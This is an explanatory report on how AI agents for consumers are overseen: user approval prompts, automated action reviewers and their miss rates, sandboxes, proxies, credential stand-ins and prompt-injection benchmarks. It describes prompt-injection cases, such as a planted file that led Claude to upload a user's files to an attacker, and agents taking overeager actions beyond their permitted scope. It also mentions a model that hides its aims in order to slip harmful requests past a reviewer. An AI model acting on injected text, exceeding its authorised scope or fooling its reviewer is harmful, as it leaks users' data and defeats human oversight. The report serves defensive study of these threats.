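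It's less clear why people who had written rules approved two-thirds of these prompts, when the other groups approved fewer than half. Selection could explain part of the gap, since those who objected most to an action may have chosen "never" and so didn't see a prompt for it. But it can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead even with the automatic blocks included. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that any request that still reaches them is reasonable, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

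Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without obstructing any required task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Their choice was understandable, because they didn't know what would come up that day and a rule covering all private information is very broad. Still, an "ask" rule is a much weaker limit than it appears. Participants rated their sense of control about equally high in all three designs.

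In the group with a model reviewer, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participant, but participants approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it sent to participants, it would have prevented all the overreach but also blocked three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

Yan's simulated day was limited because sessions averaged about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as the call to the airport, which nearly everyone approved and a real user might have been grateful for. With that call excluded, people who wrote rules still approved a larger share of the overreach prompts they saw (61%) than those asked to approve every action (32%) or those with a model reviewer (40%).

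### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one reviewer in detail. Claude Code lets the assistant read and search files, and edit files in the current project, without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the reviewer.

The reviewer is a language model that reads only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations because a persuasive one might lead the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden in a hotel listing never reach the reviewer. But without those results, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the assistant cancels booking 4471 and the parent never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant found it in a confirmation email or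 invented it.

The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first pass would block the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than 20 blocking rules, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. It treats anything the assistant chose on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

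Suppose a similar reviewer checked the family's assistant as it tried to email the school to say the children were ill. The reviewer would receive the request to book a holiday and the message to the school. These wouldn't show whether the children were ill, but the reviewer could still detect that nobody had asked for the message.

A reviewer can approve an action, block it or escalate it to the user, but Yan's reviewer could only approve or escalate. Claude Code's reviewer approves or blocks. After a block, the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The software escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

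OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex works similarly, and Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The assistant found another way forward after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. With manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

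### Misses and false blocks

The reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one. A stricter reviewer usually makes fewer misses but more false blocks. Anthropic's quick first pass missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions, in which Claude had done more than its user wanted, and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

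Anthropic's often-quoted claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour comes from this 17% miss rate. The reviewer missed about nine of only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

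Newer figures are somewhat better, though they come from artificial cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the overeager actions that OpenAI had constructed. The safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. After Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the reviewer, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Even a low rate of false blocks matters when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer with Anthropic's original error rates judges a million actions. It would block 830 of the 1,000 harmful ones, along with about 4,000 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. Each mistake does little harm if the assistant finds another route. If every block instead prompted the user for approval, users would soon learn that most prompts were false alarms.

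### What happens when the request is vague

The hardest published test of these reviewers is AmPermBench, a set of 128 software maintenance tasks from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The tasks make the user's aim clear but leave the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. In one task, the user asks the assistant to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

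Ji and colleagues found that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. More than a third of all actions were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%, because their tasks are deliberately ambiguous.

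In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code. None of them blocked out-of-scope actions at a rate reliably different from the rate for legitimate ones, so there was no good evidence that the reviewers could tell the two apart on these tasks.

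Yang and colleagues also found out why the reviewers had failed to enforce the limits. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, nobody had told the reviewers the rule that the action broke. It appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which objects the assistant could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

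| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error and changed what the assistants tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks from the start with the limits stated, none of the three assistants proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

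This makes the original scores look less damning, but it is only slightly reassuring about consumer products, because customers write vague requests. "Clear anything that clashes with the trip" leaves open whether a hospital appointment counts. Yang and colleagues took their extra sentences from the answer key, which a parent doesn't have. But an assistant could propose such a sentence itself ("I'll only move appointments that you created") and ask the parent to confirm it once at the start.

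Replacing the reviewer models in Codex and Qwen Code with stronger ones left the number of misses about the same or slightly higher. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever a case reached the second stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. Decisions also varied between runs. Claude Code's usual reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

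Some harm can't be seen in the text of an action, however clear the request is. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another, depending on the instructions in a project file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called Caper that runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no internet access, examines what the command did, and then keeps or undoes the result. On a benchmark of risky programming tasks, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems.

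Rehearsing actions in a sandbox would transfer well to calendars and documents, where software can prepare a change and discard it. It would help less with email. A sandbox can hold back a message and show it to the reviewer, but it can't show what the recipient will do with the message, and nobody can undo the message once it is sent.

### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans in August 2026 and has since extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of the Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. The safety figures it published in August are specifically for Claude Code. The practical argument for the change, which Vorwerck (2026) gives in *Running auto mode in production*,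 is that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

OpenAI similarly includes Auto-review among the safeguards for the persistent agents it runs internally, and it gives Dots a separate check before they act. The error rates Trębacz and colleagues published are for programming in Codex, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that does other tasks, such as writing to a user's landlord. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

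### Which actions deserve a prompt

For a long run of routine actions, the reviewing model looks like a better safeguard than the user. It doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught almost nothing that it missed. But customers can't easily predict its mistakes. Claude Code lets users read and edit the reviewing model's rules, which is useful to developers but probably not to families. Even someone who had read the rules couldn't have predicted which of those 24 actions it would miss next time.

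The experiment also used commands whose danger was visible in the text. Users have an advantage over a second model when an action is harmful because of something only they know, such as which appointments can't move. Assistants should ask for approval where that knowledge matters and where a mistake would do serious harm.

If an action has probability p of being unwanted and would do damage D, and the user has probability c of catching the problem, a prompt saves roughly p × D × c on average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has picked the wrong dates for a $2,000 hotel booking that the parent can't cancel. If the parent is as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session (c = 17%), a prompt is worth $3.40. If the parent is only as alert as the testers were after 50 prompts (c = 5%), it is worth $1. A prompt about a calendar entry, where a mistake might cost $5, is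 worth less than a cent even with the alert parent, and it uses up some of the attention the parent will need for the hotel booking.

Providers have long tried to ask for the user's approval only before important actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an earlier agent that used a web browser, lists user confirmation before critical actions among the agent's safeguards. Deciding which actions are critical is hard, though sending passport details and deleting something that has no backup surely are.

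For actions the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. Yan also suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrower rule. After the parent approves three messages to the same hotel, the assistant could offer to write to that hotel without asking, while still asking about new recipients.

The parent can also judge a specific prompt, such as "Send both children's passport numbers to this address?", more easily than "Allow access to mail?", which contains almost no detail. If the assistant writes the description itself, a hijacked assistant can write a misleading one. Muse avoids this weakness because its approval requests bypass the model.

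For the family trip, the parent might see three or four prompts. The assistant can search and compare hotels without asking, then present one plan with the dates, the price and the appointments it would move. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which gives some reason to hope that a parent would read this one. The payment, the passport details and the email to the school each need a separate prompt. The email needs one even though it is free to send, because the parent knows the children are well and could catch a false claim that they are ill.

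## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

Users and automated reviewers both let some harmful actions through, so the harm depends largely on what those actions can reach. Isolation limits that reach in advance. The provider runs the assistant in an environment without most of what the user owns, then adds back what the work requires.

### How isolation works

When someone starts a program on a laptop, the program normally gets that person's access. An assistant that a parent installed this way could open last year's hotel booking, but also the family's tax returns and saved browser logins. To use the disk or the network, a program sends requests, called system calls, to the kernel, which checks what the user may do. Isolation changes how the computer handles those requests.

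A process sandbox applies extra rules to one program, so the kernel blocks some requests that it would allow from the user's other programs, such as writing outside a certain folder or opening a network connection. The sandboxed program still uses the same kernel as everything else on the laptop.

A container gives a program its own view of the machine, with separate files, a separate list of running programs and usually a separate network connection. ArchWiki's *systemd-nspawn* describes one type, in which software can't change the system clock, reboot the host (the machine running the container) or load new components into the host's kernel. But a container shares the host's kernel, which handles its system calls, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a program out of any container on the machine.

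gVisor, open-source software from Google, reduces this risk by placing an extra kernel between the container and the host. The extra kernel handles most system calls itself, which exposes much less of the host's kernel to attack.

A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor keeps the VM's memory and disk separate from everything else on the host. A program that takes full control of this operating system still controls only the VM. To get out of the VM, it must exploit another flaw, typically in the hypervisor or the simulated devices.

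The ratings in this table come from Anthropic's documentation for developers.

| Type | What it still shares with the host | Strength | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | Good | Very low |
| Ordinary container | The kernel, and any connected folders | Depends on setup | Low |
| gVisor container | A small part of the kernel, and any connected folders | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
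| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the hardware, and any connected folders | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Most of these protections depend on their settings, which few consumers will ever change. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, sensibly tests each product with its default settings and counts an inconclusive test as neither a pass nor a failure.

Even a virtual machine (VM) has deliberate openings. Docker, best known for its container software, also runs AI agents in small VMs. In one mode, the agent edits the user's real project files, while in another it can only read them and works on a private copy. Supported agents also share a folder of reusable instructions, called skills, unless the user opts out. One agent's changes to that folder can become visible to agents in other sandboxes, so agents in separate VMs may still be able to influence each other.

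### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic isolates its three main products differently, largely because their users differ in how well they can supervise an assistant.

The claude.ai chat service runs code, for instance to add up a holiday budget, in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Because the code doesn't run on the customer's computer, the customer has nothing to supervise. Anthropic says its main concern was protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude can't open files on the customer's computer or keep the container's files after the session ends.

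Claude Code has to work on a developer's own files, often with the developer's tools. Its users can generally judge a command, but they had begun approving requests too readily, so Anthropic added a process sandbox. Inside it, Claude can read files and can write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Approval prompts fell by 84% because Claude no longer had to ask about commands that the sandbox confined.

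With the sandbox, a session that would have produced 50 prompts would produce about eight. Anthropic's testers became less careful as they saw more prompts, so users may well pay more attention to the prompts that remain. The 84% reduction is in interruptions and doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevents.

In Claude Code, a more privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command run outside the sandbox. This weakness is perhaps tolerable for developers, who have some chance of noticing when this happens.

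Claude Cowork's users are office workers who can't be expected to read shell commands, so Anthropic put the first version in a full virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer. The user chooses a folder for Claude to work in. The VM can access that folder and Claude's own settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. Passwords stay in the computer's password store, outside the VM.

The user can connect a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The no-deletion setting is an easy way to guard against accidents like the one that emptied Summer Yue's inbox, though it covers only files, not email. An assistant that can write to a file can still overwrite its contents.

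### Moving Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the software that repeatedly runs the model and carries out its tool calls) was inside the VM too. This was more secure than Claude Code in one respect, because no process outside the VM could grant an exception, whether in response to a clever argument or through a user's careless click.

Running the agent loop inside the VM also made Cowork fragile. If the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the user's desktop and left code execution in the VM, so Claude can now keep talking to the user when the VM crashes.

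Anthropic also moved the local connectors out of the VM. These are small programs that link Claude to other software on the same computer. They were hard to audit inside the VM and tended to break when it was updated. Some had to run outside anyway because they needed resources such as a local database.

Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security because the VM still enforces file and network limits on any code Claude runs. This is convincing for code. If Claude writes a script that tries to delete the parent's photographs, the script still can't find them unless the parent connected that folder.

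But the new design is less simple than the original. Cowork now relies on the loop to send every command into the VM, and local connectors run outside the VM, like any other program the user installs. Anthropic lets administrators decide which local connectors to allow, but a family has no administrator to make that decision.

### Limits on what can leave

File limits control what an assistant can read or damage, while egress control limits where it can send what it has read. Traffic from the sandbox usually passes through a proxy, a program that relays requests and can block them. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved addresses.

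NVIDIA's security guide for its own agent sandbox recommends starting with an empty list of approved addresses, so that the sandbox blocks every outgoing connection until someone approves the address. The guide warns that files, passwords and conversation history could leak through any approved address. For a one-time request, it recommends individual approval rather than a permanent entry on the list.

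An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 shows why containment matters. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic tried the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

The instruction came from the user, so Anthropic's safeguards for the model didn't flag it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, either by blocking the outgoing message or by keeping the credentials where Claude couldn't read them.

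A list of approved addresses suits programming, where a task may need only a handful of them. It works badly for the family trip, because the best guesthouse might be on any website. According to Notebookcheck, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, asks the user about every new site by default. Another setting lets ChatGPT check the address itself and stop only if something looks unsafe. The default brings back the frequent prompts that isolation was supposed to reduce, while the other setting relies again on a model's judgement.

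A proxy can check what a request would do as well as where it is going. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, points out that developers can use a proxy to add permissions that an outside service doesn't offer. With Gmail, for example, a proxy could refuse requests for any message not sent by the school or the hotel. Cloudflare adds that it is not easy to intercept all of a sandbox's traffic efficiently.

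### How one action passes through Muse

Meta built Muse around a proxy of this kind. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta divides each user's virtual machine in two. Muse's agent loop, its working files and every program it runs are in the runtime cell, an nspawn container of the type ArchWiki describes, with further restrictions on system calls. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it.

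The safety software runs on the same virtual machine but outside the cell. It includes Sentinel, which controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services, and models that inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model. The user's real passwords and tokens are also outside the cell, in a separate store.

Microsoft justifies such a division in its advice on agents by saying that an agent that can influence the environment containing a control may be one tool call away from bypassing that control. Open-source assistants often lack this separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four of them, including OpenClaw, and found that all four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input.

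Suppose the parent has connected Gmail and allowed Muse to read mail, but requires approval before it sends any. The parent asks Muse to find out whether last year's hotel has a ground-floor room.

1. The model, working through the software in the runtime cell, proposes an email to the hotel.
2. The request goes to Sentinel, because nothing can leave for the internet without Sentinel's approval.
3. Sentinel compares the request with the parent's permissions. It could allow the action, block it or refer it to the parent.
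4. Since sending needs approval, Sentinel asks the parent directly, without going through the model.
5. If the parent agrees, Sentinel attaches the real Gmail token and passes the request to Google.
6. The result returns to the cell, and the model continues with the task.

Attaching the real token only in the fifth step keeps real credentials away from the model. Until then, the software in the cell works with a stand-in. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes how Sentinel swaps in the real token at the network boundary. If a fraudulent hotel listing tricks the model into revealing all its credentials, the attacker gets nothing that works elsewhere. Meta says the same protection covers passwords people type into Muse's browser.

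Other products use versions of this idea. Docker's sandboxes let an agent request a signature made with the user's private key while the key stays on the host. Cowork's VM gets a limited token for each session, and cancelling that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

Stand-in credentials stop an attacker from stealing the account, but a hijacked assistant can still use Sentinel to do anything the parent has permitted. This is much better than theft, because the misuse has to pass through Sentinel each time and ends when the parent disconnects the service. A stolen password could be used from anywhere until the parent noticed and changed it.

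Muse's two walls are probably not equally strong. A full virtual machine separates one user from another. Inside it, the runtime cell and Sentinel share a kernel, as a container and its host always do. A kernel flaw could therefore let a hijacked assistant escape the cell and reach the area holding the user's credentials, though Meta's restrictions on system calls make this harder. Cowork is stronger in this respect because a full virtual machine separates the code Claude runs from the user's passwords.

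### The cloud computer given to each Dot

Users can open a Dot's cloud computer at any time to see what the Dot is doing, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026). A Dot can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Actions that might affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass Auto-review, which Codex also uses.

When a Dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the user's apps. For example, it can notice that the internet bill has gone up but can't write to the internet company. Read-only access is a sensible minimum restriction for an assistant working without a definite request, but it doesn't limit how much a Dot reads, and the user may not expect it to go through old mail unasked.

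In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI keeps passwords from the model that operates the cloud browser. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that a second model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. The agent then pauses while the user enters the password in a secure form, which sends it directly to the browser without showing it to the main model.

The protection ends once the user signs in. After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. Notebookcheck points out that anyone with this cookie can enter the account without the password or the second security code, and the cookie remains in the cloud browser after the user shuts the laptop.

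OpenAI reports that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer used in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

A cloud computer keeps the assistant away from the user's laptop, but code that escapes from a VM in a provider's cloud might reach the provider's own systems or other customers, whereas code that escapes from Cowork's VM reaches one person's desktop. Muse and Dots can also both work on the user's own computer if the user permits it, which gives up some of the cloud computer's protection.

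### Four failures and their repairs

An outside researcher found a way to get data out of Cowork through an address that Anthropic had approved. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed traffic to them. But those servers also accept file uploads from any Anthropic customer. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key belonging to the attacker. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the approved list.

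Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the VM, which passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the token issued to that VM. Anthropic had thought of an approved address as a place Claude could safely contact, but now regards each approval as granting access to every function available there. This is discouraging for consumer products, because popular services have so many functions. Approving a cloud storage service so that the assistant can fetch a boarding pass may also let it share a folder with a stranger.

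The second failure involved timing. Software projects can include settings that tell Claude Code to run certain commands automatically. Claude Code read those settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. A hostile project could therefore run its own commands before the user agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. It changed Claude Code to read a project's settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt.

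Meta's most serious known problem came to light in the weeks before Muse's launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes internal posts and security documents about several ways to escape from Muse's virtual machines. According to these documents and an anonymous source at Meta, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases.

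Meta's engineers worked nights and weekends to fix the flaws. They also reduced Muse's access to Meta's systems and restricted the network destinations that Muse and its host machines could reach. This wider effort began on 27 August and lasted several weeks, so it evidently continued after the launch on 8 September. Koebler's source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. One anonymous source isn't enough to establish how good the repairs were, and Koebler doesn't report that anyone used the flaws to steal data.

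The fourth failure was in Muse's Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls the user's Muse. The software needed no special permission from macOS. In a demonstration, Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone.

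The cause was an undocumented app setting, which Meta removed within a day. David Singleton of Meta said an attacker couldn't exploit the flaw remotely. Wardle replied that an attacker might trick a user into running the necessary software, which is a realistic worry with a product for the general public. Columbus notes that the flaw didn't defeat Muse's protections in the cloud. An attacker with the user's token wouldn't have to defeat them, because they restrain the assistant, and the token lets the attacker give it orders as the user.

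### Whether custom parts fail first

Based on its own incidents, Anthropic advises developers to be wary of custom components, because widely used ones have survived far more attacks. The hypervisors and other standard components in its products held up in those incidents, but the software it had built around them failed.

Three of the four failures fit this well, because Cowork's proxy, Claude Code's startup sequence and Muse's Mac app were all new software written by the provider. OpenClaw is also mostly new software, and its record supports the same conclusion. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities since its release, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. Some of that total reflects OpenClaw's popularity, since researchers look harder at widely used software.

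The Muse escapes are an important exception. Koebler reports that several of the flaws were in the underlying Linux virtualisation software, which companies have relied on for years. At least one was related to a flaw made public in July that had been in the code for 16 years. Surviving years of attack is evidence that software is generally sound, but these flaws suggest it is weak evidence that the software is free of any particular bug.

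Mature components may also do more damage when they fail, because so much depends on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider's custom code has ten flaws a year that each expose 100 users, and its hypervisor has one flaw every ten years that exposes a million. The custom code would then expose an average of 1,000 users a year, and the hypervisor 100,000. Meta's reward scheme for researchers reflects a similar judgement. It pays up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

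Anthropic's rule therefore helps a provider decide where to look first for bugs, but it doesn't justify assuming that the hypervisor is secure. Meta's response to the escapes, which was to restrict what the host machines could contact, is the right complement to the rule because it reduced what an attacker would gain from the next escape, whichever component caused it.

### What isolation leaves open

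An assistant completely isolated from the outside world couldn't book a holiday. OpenAI's cloud browser was originally much more isolated than it is now. According to an early version of OpenAI's help page, the browser did not accept passwords or complete payments, and a task stopped if a website required either. It could find flights on the user's dates, but the user had to buy them. OpenAI later added sign-ins, which made the browser far more useful but also gave the assistant access to logged-in accounts.

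Each connector is a deliberate opening of the same kind. Permission to send email is an especially wide opening because an email account can send almost anything to almost anyone. A provider can narrow it by restricting the recipients, but some opening has to remain for the assistant to send email at all.

Suppose the parent has allowed Muse to email the school without asking each time, and Muse sends the false message that the children are ill. Sentinel checks that the parent has permitted messages to the school, attaches the real token and passes the email to Google, which delivers it. The runtime cell is intact and no password has leaked, so a stronger virtual machine would not have stopped the email.

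## Limiting what hostile content can make an assistant do

A stranger can cause the same sort of email through prompt injection, for instance by adding an instruction to a hotel listing for any AI reading it to write to the school. Since isolation can't prevent this either, providers train models to ignore hostile text, and researchers have designed systems in which a model that follows it anyway can do little.

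### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A language model receives all its input, including the provider's instructions, the parent's request and the hotel listing, as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The software adds markers that label where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give priority to the provider's and the user's words. But the markers are also tokens, and the model computes its next words from the whole sequence. No separate mechanism keeps the listing from influencing those words.

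Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the database a command with gaps in it and supplying the form entries separately, so that the database treats the entries only as values.

This fix is hard to copy because an assistant has to interpret what it reads. "Please reply with your arrival time to confirm the booking" is an instruction from a stranger that the parent wants the assistant to follow. "Please reply with your passport details" has the same form, and an honest hotel might send it too. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all large language models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

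Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text in front of an assistant that reads that user's email. In a closed research system, an attacker would first have to get text past the researchers, who choose what the model reads. An attacker using email doesn't need to choose a particular victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every vulnerable assistant that summarises it.

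The parent may never open the email, and the records may not reveal the attack either. Anthropic warns that when a hostile message has steered an assistant into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore inspects what tools return before the model acts on it. This includes results from trusted connectors, because a sound connector can still deliver a hostile email.

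### How often attacks succeed

The security firm Gray Swan hides attacks in realistic tasks and counts how often a model carries out the attacker's instruction. In one of its benchmarks, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, and attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures.

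Gray Swan has since built a benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. It tests attacks meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. The table combines the July results, which Schneier discussed in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), with the September results in Anthropic's system card.

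| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July version | Success within 15 attempts, September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

Claude models clearly have the lowest attack success rates. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other companies' models in September, when most of the rest had rates between 24% and 53%. But the rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled between versions of the test, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and Anthropic changed which of its general safety filters were on. A published rate therefore depends heavily on which attacks the testers used.

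The rate also depends on how the assistant works. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in that setting, and none succeeded when it used tools such as connectors. This suggests that an assistant may be safer booking through a connector than clicking through the hotel's website, although the connector still needs suitable limits.

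Gray Swan's strongest automated attacker did far better, succeeding in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. It had trained on the same 40 programming scenarios it attacked, and it made 200 attempts at each. Adding Anthropic's probes, which look for signs of injection in tool call results, cut the success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

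Without probes, all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, an older model that handles requests a filter flags as possibly related to cybersecurity. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is a good result for the new model, but the product customers use also includes the older one.

The results for browsing are more encouraging. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork against 110 hostile web environments, with ten attempts at each. 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with an automated reviewer of the model's actions. However, Anthropic developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to the newer model or to auto mode.

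Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI figures showing that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which users type, but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Resistance to indirect injections matters more for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

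### What small rates mean for millions of users

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and attackers target one in 1,000 of them each month, or 10,000 people. If each target receives one attack and 0.1% of attacks work, attackers succeed against about 10 people a month. If they instead make 100 adaptive attempts on each target and succeed against 5.5% of targets, the number is about 550.

Reaching 550 would take up to a million attempts, which a provider might well notice. Attackers could also send more email. If spam filters let it through, one message to all 10 million users would succeed about 10,000 times at the 0.1% rate.

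Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but less convincing for a consumer product. An attacker can sign up for Muse like any other customer and refine a message against that account before sending it to anyone else. A message selected this way might work much more often than the average attack in a benchmark. The provider's best chance of stopping it may be to notice the attacker's experiments.

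Many failed attacks are also weaker evidence of security than they appear. Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He agrees that training has made such attacks much harder, but still wouldn't rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.05%. At that rate, attacks on the 10,000 hypothetical targets would succeed five times a month.

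### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to leave them nothing serious to do. In any one session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's version is slightly broader because property C also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as deleting an inbox.

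The family's assistant needs all three properties. It reads hotel listings written by strangers, can open the parent's mailbox, and makes bookings. Removing any one of them would protect the family but also take away part of the service.

| Property removed | How the assistant would plan the trip | What the parent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only mail from known senders and pages from a few approved companies | Reviews, unfamiliar guesthouses and most price comparisons |
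| Private data | It searches the web without access to the mailbox, calendar or saved logins | The parent has to look up the term dates, check for clashes and enter the family's details |
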